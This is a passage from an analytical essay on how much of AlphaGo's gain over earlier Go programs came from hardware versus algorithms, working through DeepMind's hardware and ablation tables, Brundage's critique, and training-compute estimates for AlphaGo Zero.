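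The supercomputer may not have helped MoGo much, though. A month later Crazy Stone, on an eight-core computer, beat the professional Kaori Aoba with an eight-stone handicap. Kim was an 8 dan and Aoba a 4 dan, so by Wedd's conversion the two results imply nearly the same strength, even though MoGo had 400 times as many cores. Each result is a single game, and the programs and opponents differed. But together with the poor returns that Pachi got from its cluster, the results suggest that ignoring the supercomputers distorted the estimate less than their core counts would imply.

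Grace's cautions are mostly about selection. People tend to notice and report problems where progress is fast, and an author may choose examples to make a case for funding. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than others, because developers aim at them. Grace therefore recommends treating many of the estimates as optimistic and trusting competitions more than retrospective comparisons.

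If the records exaggerate how fast Go programs improved, the estimated hardware share is too low, because the residual method assigns all of the excess to software. With a doubling every two years, 100 points per doubling and 130 points per stone, the hardware share is 38% if programs gained one stone a year and 48% if they gained 0.8 stones.

There is also a question of whether "hardware" and "software" are the right two categories. In *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, last updated in February 2016, Wedd gives an informal list of reasons why programs kept getting stronger, without weighting them:

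- More people worked on the programs. The early ones were the work of a few amateurs, but from about 1990 growing numbers of programmers worked on Go full time, increasingly in teams.
- Processor power kept doubling every two years, although Go programs could not always use it.
- After 2006, tree search let programs make good use of many processors at once.
- Programmers started to consider deep neural networks for Go late in 2014, and these proved very effective.
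- Massive processor power became easier to get, through graphics cards and rented computers. One person could hire a thousand processors for two hours.
- Large companies, among them Google and Facebook, put substantial resources into Go software.

Tree search is listed as a reason more processors became useful, so it belongs partly to both hardware and software. Money from large companies could pay for programmers as well as processors. Grace's figures for Go end in 2013, before the neural networks and most of the corporate spending, so they cannot be extended to AlphaGo without new measurements.

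## What AlphaGo's 2016 hardware and component tests measured

The returns per doubling measured for Pachi and MoGo cannot simply be applied to AlphaGo, which used different software and ran on different chips. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo itself. In one set of tests they ran the same program on different hardware, and in another they removed parts of the program. They also rated several earlier programs on the same scale, so readers have used their tables to divide AlphaGo's gain between hardware and software.

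### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search guided by two neural networks. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned from about 30 million positions in strong players' games on KGS, and the version used in matches predicted the human's next move about 55% of the time. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win as a single number. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the policy networks played against themselves.

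As in the basic search, each move's score is its average result plus a bonus that favours moves the program has rarely tried. In AlphaGo the bonus also depends on the policy network:

5 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the network's probability for the move and, as before, N counts visits to the position and n counts tries of the move. For example, after 1,000 visits, a move that the program has tried 100 times gets a bonus of 0.31 if the policy network gave it 20%, but only 0.016 if the network gave it 1%. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one fast playout.

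The search and the playouts run on ordinary processors (CPUs), and the networks run on graphics processors (GPUs). The search continues while the networks evaluate positions. The program adds a position to the tree and sends it to the policy network only after about 40 visits, and it adjusts this threshold to suit the speed of the GPUs. With fewer GPUs, the search runs about as fast as before, but the networks guide less of it.

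AlphaGo also had a distributed version that ran on many machines. One master machine held the whole search tree and sent positions to CPUs and GPUs on other machines, whereas each machine in Pachi's cluster had built its own tree.

### How the ratings were computed

Silver and colleagues used BayesElo, a free program by Rémi Coulom that fits ratings to all the results at once. It starts from the assumption that players are close in strength, so a large difference takes many games to establish. In an example from Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating*, a player who wins a single game is rated 82 points above the opponent, and one who wins ten out of ten is rated 338 above.

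The rating formula in the AlphaGo paper seems to contain a slip. It uses the natural exponential, which would give a player with a 230-point lead a 64% chance of winning. Elsewhere the paper equates a 230-point lead with a 79% chance, which matches the usual formula with powers of ten. Coulom's documentation also uses the usual formula, so the paper's ratings are in ordinary Elo points.

The scale is anchored to the European champion Fan Hui, whose rating was 2,908. The distributed version played ten games against him in October 2015, winning all five formal games and three of the five faster informal ones. Eight wins out of ten fit the 232-point lead that the ratings imply, but they are also consistent with any lead from zero to nearly 490 points. An error in the anchor would raise or lower all the programs' ratings equally, so it wouldn't affect the differences between them.

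### The hardware tests

The hardware tests covered these configurations, with 2 seconds per move:

| Version | GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 1 | 2,203 |
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 2 | 2,393 |
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 4 | 2,564 |
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 16 | 2,778 |
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 32 | 2,867 |
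| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 |
| Single machine | 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 |
| Single machine | 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 |
| Single machine | 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 |
| Distributed | 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 |
| Distributed | 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 |

The figure of 2 seconds per move may not be right. The ratings of 2,890 and 3,140 and the distributed version's 77% score against the single machine also appear in the results of a tournament with 5 seconds per move. Either one of the time labels is wrong or the team pooled games at both speeds. Either way, the tables don't show how much AlphaGo gained from extra thinking time.

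The return per doubling of GPUs comes from dividing each gain in rating by the number of doublings:

| GPUs | Elo gained | Doublings | Elo per doubling | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 557 | 1 | 557 | nothing |
| 2 to 4 | 112 | 1 | 112 | nothing |
| 4 to 8 | 40 | 1 | 40 | nothing |
| 8 to 64 | 47 | 3 | 16 | threads fell from 40 to 12, CPUs rose ninefold |
| 64 to 112 | 142 | 0.81 | 176 | threads doubled, CPUs rose 1.8 times |
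| 112 to 176 | 61 | 0.65 | 94 | threads rose 1.7 times, CPUs 1.6 times |
| 176 to 280 | 28 | 0.67 | 42 | threads and CPUs rose 1.6 times |

AlphaGo gained 557 Elo points when it went from 1 GPU to 2. It gained an average of 76 points per doubling from 2 to 8 GPUs, and 54 per doubling from 8 GPUs to the largest distributed version.

The second GPU probably added so much strength because a single GPU left the search with very little help from the networks. The paper gives both 3 and 4.8 milliseconds for one run of the policy network, so one GPU could evaluate only about 400 to 700 positions in 2 seconds. In that time, 40 threads could run up to 80,000 playouts. A version tuned for one GPU, perhaps with a smaller network or less weight on the value network, might well have lost less from having only one. The 557-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware helps a program designed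 for the machine it runs on.

The distributed results are harder to interpret because threads, CPUs and GPUs all changed together. The smallest distributed version had eight times as many GPUs as the single machine but fewer than a third as many search threads, and it won only 52% of its games against the single machine. The fairest comparison is between the two versions with 40 threads. Increasing the GPUs from 8 to 176 and using 25 times as many CPUs added 250 points, or 56 per doubling of GPUs.

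Adding search threads also made the single machine stronger, with its 8 GPUs unchanged. Doubling the threads from 1 to 2 added 190 points, and the later doublings added 171, 101, 113 and 89. Each step doubled only the search, not the whole machine, because the networks ran no faster.

Another of the paper's tests measured the effect of a slower policy network. Silver and colleagues averaged the network's output over 2, 4 or 8 rotations and reflections of the board, which made it slightly more accurate but much slower. Without averaging, a larger version of the network (256 filters per layer, against 192 in the match version) used on its own won 67% of its games against the match version. With all eight views averaged, it won 69%. When the larger network was used inside the search, averaging all eight views raised the time per position from 7.1 to 55.3 milliseconds and lowered the score from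 55% to 5%. That is a loss of about 550 Elo points from three halvings of the policy network's speed, or more than 180 per halving.

#### How firm the returns are

Many of these differences rest on few games. The version with four GPUs beat the one with two in 71% of games, with a 95% interval of 59% to 82%, so diminishing returns after the second GPU are fairly clear. The evidence is much weaker at the top of the range. The version with 280 GPUs scored 53% against the one with 176, with an interval of 39% to 67%, which is consistent with anything from a loss of 78 rating points to a gain of 123. The version with 112 GPUs won 64% of its games against the one with 176, although its rating is 61 points lower. The width of the interval for that result suggests that the two versions played only about twenty games.

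The ratings above 2,890 also come almost entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo. The distributed version won every game against other programs, which shows that it was much stronger but not by how much. Self-play may overstate the gains, since Pachi's cluster gained only about 60% as much against Fuego as in self-play. If AlphaGo's 250-point gain shrank by the same proportion against a different kind of opponent, it would be about 150 points.

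### Removing components

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's components by running the program with one or more parts left out, on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, at 5 seconds per move. The last column gives the loss compared with the full program.

| Parts in use | GPUs for policy / value network | Elo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network, playouts | 2 / 6 | 2,890 | – |
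| Policy network, playouts | 8 / 0 | 2,416 | 474 |
| Policy network, value network | 2 / 6 | 2,177 | 713 |
| Value network, playouts | 0 / 8 | 2,077 | 813 |
| Value network | 0 / 8 | 1,655 | 1,235 |
| Policy network, without search | 0 / 0 | 1,517 | 1,373 |
| Playouts | 0 / 0 | 1,457 | 1,433 |

Every version used tree search except the policy network alone. In the versions without a policy network, a fast rule based on small patterns supplied the move probabilities, so these searches still had some guidance. When one network was missing, the other got all eight GPUs, so the measured loss in strength is net of any gain from the extra hardware.

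Darren Cook noted on the programmers' mailing list that any two of the three components were enough to beat the best earlier programs. In *Game Over*, Coulom (2016) called the value network the most original idea in the AlphaGo paper, but removing it weakened AlphaGo less than removing either of the other two.

The three losses in the first rows of the table, 474, 713 and 813, can't be added up to explain AlphaGo's strength. They total 2,000 points, but the full program was only 1,433 points above its weakest variant. How much a part adds depends on which others are present. The value network added 474 points to a program that already had the policy network and playouts, and 620 to one that had only playouts. Playouts, by contrast, added more to the program that already had more parts, with a gain of 713 points when both networks were present and 422 when only the value network was.

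Search is the component that depends most on the computing power used during play. The policy network alone chooses a move after a single evaluation, which takes a few milliseconds. Adding a search with playouts raised its rating from 1,517 to 2,416, while a search with the value network raised it to 2,177. A search with both raised it by 1,373 points. Some of that gain came from software, because developers had to write the search and train the value network for a week, but a program with only milliseconds per move could not have achieved any of it.

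The component ratings are also less precise than they look, because the variants had different strengths and weaknesses. For instance, the policy network alone won 78% of its games against the playouts-only version, which implies a lead of 220 points, but their ratings are only 60 points apart. This is probably because the playouts-only version did better against Pachi, winning 78% of those games while the policy network won only 55%. BayesElo gives each player a single rating, so the ratings could not match both sets of results.

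The same problem affects the comparison between playouts and the value network. By the ratings, the program with the policy network and playouts was 239 points stronger than the one with the policy and value networks. But it won 61% of their direct games, which corresponds to a lead of only 78 points. The table is therefore weak evidence that playouts mattered much more to AlphaGo than the value network did.

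### The earlier programs in the tournament

The tournament at 5 seconds per move included the strongest programs of the time and the older, knowledge-based GNU Go. A program's KGS rank here is the highest that any version of it had held.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Limit per move | KGS rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 5 seconds | – | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 5 seconds | – | 2,890 |
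| Crazy Stone 2015 | 32 | – | 5 seconds | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| Zen 5 | 8 | – | 5 seconds | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Pachi 10.99 | 16 | – | 400,000 playouts | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | 100,000 playouts | – | 1,148 |
| GNU Go 3.8 | 1 | – | level 10 | 5 kyu | 431 |

Every program except distributed AlphaGo ran on a single machine with the same specifications, using the best hardware configuration it supported. Single-machine AlphaGo was rated 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone, but it used 50% more CPUs as well as eight GPUs, while Crazy Stone used no GPUs.

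AlphaGo's playouts-only version was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, even though it had 48 CPUs to Crazy Stone's 32. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo's playouts contained less hand-written Go knowledge than those of the leading programs. AlphaGo without its networks is therefore not a substitute for the best earlier software, and an estimate of the networks' contribution that starts from it will be larger than AlphaGo's actual improvement over Crazy Stone.

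How many ranks AlphaGo's 961-point lead represents depends on how many points a rank is worth. Silver and colleagues take 230 points as roughly one dan on KGS, which makes the lead about four ranks. But their own ratings put GNU Go, at 5 kyu, and Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, 1,498 points apart. Those two programs are ten ranks apart, so each rank would be worth about 150 points and AlphaGo's lead would be more than six ranks.

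Their handicap games give a more direct conversion between handicap stones and rating points. With four handicap stones, Crazy Stone's rating rose by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458. White kept the usual 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and the paper counts four stones under this rule as three free moves, although Google Research described them as four. Each free move was therefore worth 199 points to Crazy Stone, 175 to Zen and 153 to Pachi. These values are close to the 174 to 217 points per grade that the 1998 European formula gives between 1 dan and 5 dan, and both increase with playing strength.

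### What the tests hold fixed

Every configuration in the hardware tests used the same trained networks. The tests therefore measure the value of playing compute to one finished program, and training compute is the same in every row. It was considerable:

- The policy network trained on 50 GPUs for about three weeks.
- It then improved through games against earlier versions of itself, on 50 GPUs for a day.
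- The value network trained on 50 GPUs for a week.

That is about 1,450 GPU-days, without counting the 30 million self-play games that produced the value network's training positions. A single-machine AlphaGo that makes 100 moves at 5 seconds each uses about 1.1 GPU-hours, so training took as much GPU time as some 30,000 games. Petr Baudiš, one of Pachi's authors, thought that huge computational resources were a big part of AlphaGo's success and that training was where it needed them most. The hardware tests can't confirm or refute this, because none of them used networks with less training. (Later versions of AlphaGo provide better evidence on training.)

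The tournament ran Crazy Stone, Zen and the other older programs on one hardware configuration each, so it doesn't show how much they would have gained from a larger machine. Applying AlphaGo's 56 points per doubling to them would be risky, since that figure comes from a program with neural networks and from the upper end of that program's hardware range.

All of AlphaGo's single-machine tests used 48 CPUs, so they don't show how much its playing strength depended on the number of CPUs. The AlphaGo paper gives the number of processors but not their models, which makes it hard to convert the results into operations per second or compare the hardware with other machines.

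Baudiš also wondered how strong AlphaGo would be on a normal computer with one GPU. The closest test used one GPU and 48 CPUs, far more CPUs than a normal computer had. That version was 252 points above Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues did not report a test of the full program on Crazy Stone's hardware, which had 32 CPUs and no GPU.

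## Splits of AlphaGo's gain between hardware and algorithms

Silver and colleagues did not say how much of AlphaGo's lead came from its hardware. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, addressed the question in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), a post published a month after their paper and shortly before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. He argued that hardware had contributed so much that people should be at least slightly less impressed by the result, but he didn't put a percentage on either share. When calculated from the published ratings, the software share ranges from 21% to 100%, depending on which version of AlphaGo one compares with the older programs.

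### Brundage's argument

Brundage started from tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. With the same networks and search, more hardware raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength.

Adding a second GPU accounts for more than half of that range. The one-GPU version was rated 2,181 and the largest cluster 3,168, and the second GPU added 557 of the 987 points between them. (Another version, rated near 2,200, had all eight GPUs but ran only one search thread, which is more a limit on the program than on the hardware.) From two GPUs up to the largest cluster, the range is 430 points, which still gives the stronger version a 92% chance of winning but is only about two ranks at 230 points per rank.

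The comparison with older programs was also uneven, since single-machine AlphaGo had eight GPUs and Crazy Stone had none. Brundage wrote that if DeepMind had shown the one-GPU version instead, it would have been only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. Its lead over Crazy Stone was 252 points, enough to win 81% of games between the two.

DeepMind's chart also left out the newest rival programs. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly held 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Facebook's darkforest, which also used neural networks, had reached 5 dan after gaining two or three ranks in a few months.

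Brundage argued more broadly that AI has several "states of the art" at once. Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) had distinguished an algorithm's performance on an average consumer computer from its performance on the world's largest cluster. Crazy Stone represented the best that a small team could do with a small machine, and distributed AlphaGo the best that more than a dozen leading researchers could do with an enormous one. The performance gap between them therefore combines the effects of at least three differences, in algorithms, computing power and staff. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than in the headline comparison.

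Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) later gave an example of keeping two records, using Atari video games. It reported that the best program's median score was 434%, where 100% is the score of a professional game tester. The best score with roughly the computing resources of the 2016 programs was 223%. There is no equivalent of this second figure for AlphaGo.

### What the slope can show

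Brundage also plotted AlphaGo's rating against its number of GPUs and extended the trend to five minutes per move, closer to the pace of the Lee Sedol match. The line reached about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. Going from 2 seconds to 5 minutes per move is 7.2 doublings, so reaching that rating from the largest cluster's would take about 46 points per doubling. This is similar to the gain per doubling at the top of the hardware range, but the projection assumes that extra time raises the rating as much as extra GPUs do. AlphaGo won the match, but DeepMind had been improving the program in the meantime, so the result did not test the projection.

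In a 2017 blog post on trends in AI performance, Sarah Constantin reproduced Brundage's graph and took it to mean that exponential growth in hardware had produced only linear or slower growth in Elo, and that doing better would take new algorithms. Constantin also described the returns to processing power in games as roughly proportional. The two descriptions are compatible because Elo is logarithmic, with every 120 points doubling the odds of winning. If each doubling of hardware adds 120 points, the odds grow in proportion to the hardware.

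From 1 GPU to 280, AlphaGo gained an average of 121 points per doubling of GPUs, so its odds of winning grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of GPUs. But that average again depends on the one-GPU version. From 2 GPUs to 280, the average gain is 60 points per doubling, and the odds grow only with the square root of the number of GPUs.

Constantin also suggested that deep learning mattered in games mainly as a way to turn faster hardware into better play, and doubted that it had beaten the existing trend. The graph can't settle this, because every point on it comes from the same trained networks, and the slope could be steep even if the software gain was also large.

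### One split with three baselines

A split needs a starting point and an end point. Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in DeepMind's tournament, had a rating of 1,929, and AlphaGo on its match cluster had 3,140. The gap is 1,211 points. One can take some version of AlphaGo as a baseline, count its lead over Crazy Stone as software, and count the rest of the gap as hardware. With the full single machine as the baseline,

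software share = (2,890 − 1,929) / (3,140 − 1,929) = 961 / 1,211 = 79%.

The table gives the result for the three obvious baselines, and for the two-GPU version as well.

| AlphaGo baseline | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Software share | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, 48 CPUs | 2,181 | 252 | 21% | 79% |
| 2 GPUs, 48 CPUs | 2,738 | 809 | 67% | 33% |
| 8 GPUs, 48 CPUs | 2,890 | 961 | 79% | 21% |
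| 176 GPUs, 1,202 CPUs | 3,140 | 1,211 | 100% | 0% |

Putting one more graphics card in the baseline machine moves 46 percentage points from hardware to software.

The one-GPU baseline is closest to Crazy Stone's hardware, and it is the one that suits Brundage's argument. But DeepMind had designed this AlphaGo for eight GPUs, so part of the 557-point loss comes from running the program on hardware it wasn't designed for. According to Clark (2017), in *Import AI Issue 44*, the later AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie in May 2017 ran on a single board of Google's TPUs, chips made for neural networks. A strong program evidently did not need a cluster, though a TPU is not an ordinary GPU. The one-GPU baseline also errs in the other direction, since it still had a GPU and 16 more CPUs than Crazy Stone, and the split counts whatever these added as software.

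The single-machine baseline runs AlphaGo roughly as its developers intended, but it credits the contribution of eight GPUs to software. Using the cluster as the baseline makes the hardware share zero by definition, which would be right only if Crazy Stone could have gained nothing from a cluster.

The end points are also open to dispute. If Zen19X was one rank, or 230 points, stronger than the Zen in the tournament, its rating would have been about 2,118. Using Zen19X in place of Crazy Stone lowers the software share to 6% on the one-GPU baseline and 76% on the single-machine baseline. This makes AlphaGo's own contribution look smaller, but if Zen19X had improved because of neural networks, the substitution only moves part of the software gain to an earlier program. Correcting for self-play would raise the software share. If the cluster's 250-point advantage over the single machine was worth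 only 150 points against other opponents, the share would be 86% on the single-machine baseline.

A better measurement would run old and new software on the same machine. The nearest thing to this is a set of ratings for Zen that a contributor quoted in the forum thread *AlphaGo and custom hardware?* (2017):

| Version of Zen | Hardware | Elo on a computer Go server |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1 CPU core | 2,979 |
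| With deep learning | 1 CPU core | 3,748 |
| With deep learning | 1 CPU core, 1 GPU | 4,115 |

The new software added 769 points on one core and the GPU added another 367, so software accounts for 68% of the total. These ratings are on a different scale from DeepMind's, so the 769 points can't be used in the AlphaGo calculation. The 769 points probably also include ordinary improvements to Zen, whose developers had had more than a year to study AlphaGo's published methods. Still, a gain of this size on a single core is strong evidence that neural networks did more for Go programs than let them use bigger machines. The figures don't count the hardware the developers used to train the networks.

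### The older programs on a cluster

Brundage proposed scaling up Crazy Stone or Zen19X to a cluster comparable to AlphaGo's, and thought the best comparison might be with darkforest on equal hardware. Nobody seems to have published either test. Coulom wrote in a reply to Laskos that many Go programs could already search on several machines and "scale rather well", so the cluster test would have been feasible.

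The Elo gains per hardware doubling measured on other programs allow a rough estimate of hardware's share of the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo. Going from Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs to the match cluster's 1,202 is 5.2 doublings. Hardware's share would be the Elo Crazy Stone gained from those doublings, divided by the 1,211-point gap.

| Elo per doubling | Where the figure comes from | Crazy Stone's gain | Hardware share |
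|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Pachi's cluster against Fuego | 167 | 14% |
| 50 | Pachi at the top of its tested range | 262 | 22% |
| 100 | Pachi mid-range, MoGo's cluster in self-play | 523 | 43% |
| 231 | Needed to equal distributed AlphaGo | 1,211 | 100% |

To match AlphaGo on the same number of CPUs, Crazy Stone would have needed more than twice the best return in the table, at a scale where returns were already shrinking. So it is very unlikely that hardware alone held the older programs back. Hardware's share could still fall anywhere in a wide range, though, and none of these returns come from Crazy Stone.

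"Comparable" is also ambiguous, because Crazy Stone could not use AlphaGo's 176 GPUs. A fair test might give Crazy Stone extra CPUs instead. If each GPU counted as 50 CPUs, an arbitrary figure, the hardware increase would be 8.3 doublings, and hardware's share would be 34% at 50 points per doubling and 68% at 100.

Brundage found no then-current program using more than about 36 CPUs, and described the largest AlphaGo cluster as having significantly more computing power than any Go program before it. That may well be true of total arithmetic, because of the GPUs, but it isn't true of CPUs if one of AlphaGo's CPUs is about equal to one core. The largest AlphaGo had 1,920 CPUs, while *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search for HPC Systems* (Schäfers, 2014) describes a program called Gomorra whose search ran on up to 2,048 cores.

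Gomorra avoided the main weakness of Pachi's cluster, where every machine grew its own tree. Gomorra's machines each stored part of one large shared tree, and a simulation moved from machine to machine as it went down the tree. Each machine also kept copies of the most visited positions and regularly exchanged updates about them. The drawback, even with a fast network, is that many simulations start without the results of the others. Schäfers kept about five simulations in progress for each working core, so a thousand cores would have 5,000 under way at once. In a thesis on parallel tree search, Christoph (2020) found that several designs that distribute a single tree gained only limited strength from more machines.

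Schäfers considered more simulations an "almost safe" way to make a program stronger. Gomorra competed with the strongest programs of its day but was not far stronger than them, and Schäfers wrote in 2014 that no program could yet compete with the best humans. This is evidence that some 2,000 cores did not bring a search program to AlphaGo's level, and it is better evidence than an extrapolation. It is weaker evidence about Crazy Stone, which may have been the better program to begin with.

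Schäfers also explains why extra computation helps little in capturing races. These races require long sequences of exact moves in one part of the board. Humans work out the sequence once and reuse it, but the search has to find it again each time it tries a different move elsewhere, because that move starts a new branch of the tree.

### How strong the networks were without search

Another reply to Brundage is that AlphaGo's policy network could compete with search programs without searching, so its strength owed almost nothing to the compute used during play. Silver and colleagues report that a version improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network, which had learned only from human games, had won 11%. If Pachi was equally strong in both tests, the difference is about 660 Elo points, with hardly any change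 in the computation per move.

Brundage went further and wrote that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed every existing program that used tree search. The tournament results contradict this. The policy network alone was rated 412 Elo points below Crazy Stone and won only 8% of its games against that program. Brundage may have been thinking of the version without playouts, which beat all the earlier programs but still used tree search.

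Darkforest's policy network alone held a rank of 3 dan against humans on the KGS server, and the full program held 5 dan, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Tian and Zhu (2015) report in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* that a version called darkfores1 won 47 of 57 games against 1-dan players and 18 of 29 against 3-dan players. Pachi had needed a cluster of 64 machines to hold 3 dan on KGS.

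These results show that AlphaGo's strength did not come from hardware alone. They don't show that software produced its lead over Crazy Stone, because the network alone had no such lead. A network that needs little compute to play can still need a lot to train, and none of the splits above include training compute.

### Adjusting for data and effort

Brundage wanted to adjust for data and effort as well as hardware. AlphaGo's policy network learned from about 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, and in early 2016 nobody knew how much the program depended on them. AlphaGo Zero later reached AlphaGo's level without human games, but it is still unknown how strong the 2015 program would have been without them.

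The value network shows how closely data and hardware are connected. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it on the 30 million self-play positions instead, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. DeepMind had too few human games and used computation to generate more data, so an adjustment for data would have to count those positions as a product of hardware.

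Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on darkforest at Facebook. The AlphaGo team included experts in computer Go such as David Silver and Aja Huang, whose earlier program Erica had won a gold medal at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. Their knowledge of the game shaped the program. For example, the policy network's inputs include the number of empty points next to each group and whether certain capturing sequences work. A version whose network was given only the positions of the stones won 15% of its games against the normal version, which makes it about 300 rating points weaker.

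Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* suggests measuring effort in research years weighted by quality, or in funding. Either measure would help in judging whether AlphaGo was ahead of schedule. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Small teams had produced most of the trend, so a sudden increase in staff and money could be expected to lead to faster progress.

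But adjusting for effort lowers the progress per researcher without lowering the software share. Software improves through programmers' work, so a better algorithm counts as a software gain however many people wrote it. The exception is work that fast computers made possible, since, as Brundage also noted, better hardware lets researchers run more experiments and find good algorithms sooner. No one can isolate that effect from the published ratings.

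Brundage also argued that these algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that hardware speed doubles every two years. A cluster of 280 GPUs from ten years earlier would then have matched about nine of AlphaGo's GPUs. That is close to the single-machine version, which was rated 2,890, below the full cluster but far above Crazy Stone. Training would have been the greater obstacle. The networks took 29 days to train on 50 GPUs, not counting the self-play games for the value network. The same work would have taken two and a half years on machines ten years older and 81 years on machines twenty years older.

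## Training compute in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo

Dividing progress between hardware and software according to the compute used during play gives an odd result for the later versions of AlphaGo, which became much stronger while running on fewer chips. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports their ratings at 5 seconds per move. AlphaGo Fan is the distributed program from the 2016 tests.

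| Version | Known for | Playing hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days of training) | Learned without human games | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | One evaluation per move | – | 3,055 |

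From AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero the rating rose by 1,446 points, while the number of TPUs fell by a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. If each doubling is worth 56 points, as in the 2016 hardware tests, the smaller machine should have cost about 200 points. Software then has to account for 1,647 points, which is 114% of the gain, and the hardware share is −14%. At the 200 points per doubling reported for ELF OpenGo, the software share is 150%. (Both figures assume that the TPUs were of the same kind.)

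Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, about 1,540 points above the 2016 policy network on its own and within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs. Search added another 2,130 points.

The gaps between the top ratings would probably be smaller if they were measured against human players. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the rating calculation because AlphaGo's ratings otherwise came out "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Only the two older versions played in those matches. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11 in a separate match with two hours per player. That result implies a lead of 363 points, close to the 327 in the table, but it also comes from games between two closely related programs.

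AlphaGo Zero had a better network design as well as more training. It used one network to both choose moves and evaluate positions, and the network was residual, with shortcut connections that make very deep networks easier to train. To test these changes, the team trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games. Switching to a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. Some of the gain came from extra computation, since the residual network had 39 layers and the older design had 12 in each of its two networks. But a gain of about 1,200 points from the same games is good evidence of a large software improvement.

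### What AlphaGo Zero's training cost

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. It chose each move in its training games with a search of 1,600 simulations, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. The 40-day run produced 29 million games, about as many as DeepMind had generated for the original AlphaGo's value network in 2016, but each move took roughly 1,600 times as many network evaluations.

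DeepMind did not publish the number of machines that played these games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates it for the shorter, three-day run, which produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. With an average of 211 moves per game, that is 414 million seconds of play. Completing it in three days would take 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs if each machine had four. At Google's public price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, the run would have cost about $3.0 million. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network twice as deep, so its estimated cost is $35.4 million.

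Other estimates differ severalfold. The blog post *AlphaGo Zero* estimated that self-play used 2,000 TPUs, less than a third as many. In *Zero performance*, a thread on the Go programmers' mailing list, a contributor reported that a single GPU took 9.3 seconds per self-play move and calculated that repeating the 29 million games would take it about 1,700 years.

The public price also overstates what DeepMind paid. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of the public price, which makes the final run about $3 million. Carey put the total, including earlier experiments, at $3 million to $10 million. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but the company used it for other projects too.

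Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. A direct count based on the size of the network gives about twice as much. The 40-day run played 29 million games of 211 moves, with 1,600 evaluations per move and roughly 33 billion operations per evaluation, which comes to about 3,800 petaflop/s-days. A gap of this size is to be expected, since OpenAI aims only for accuracy within a factor of 2 to 3 in estimates of this kind.

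OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) charted the compute used in the largest AI training runs since 2012, and AlphaGo Zero used the most. Compute grew 300,000-fold (18.2 doublings) from the first entry, the image-recognition network AlexNet, to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law would have given a 7-fold increase (2.8 doublings) over the same period. OpenAI attributed some of the rest to chips designed for AI, but most of it to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

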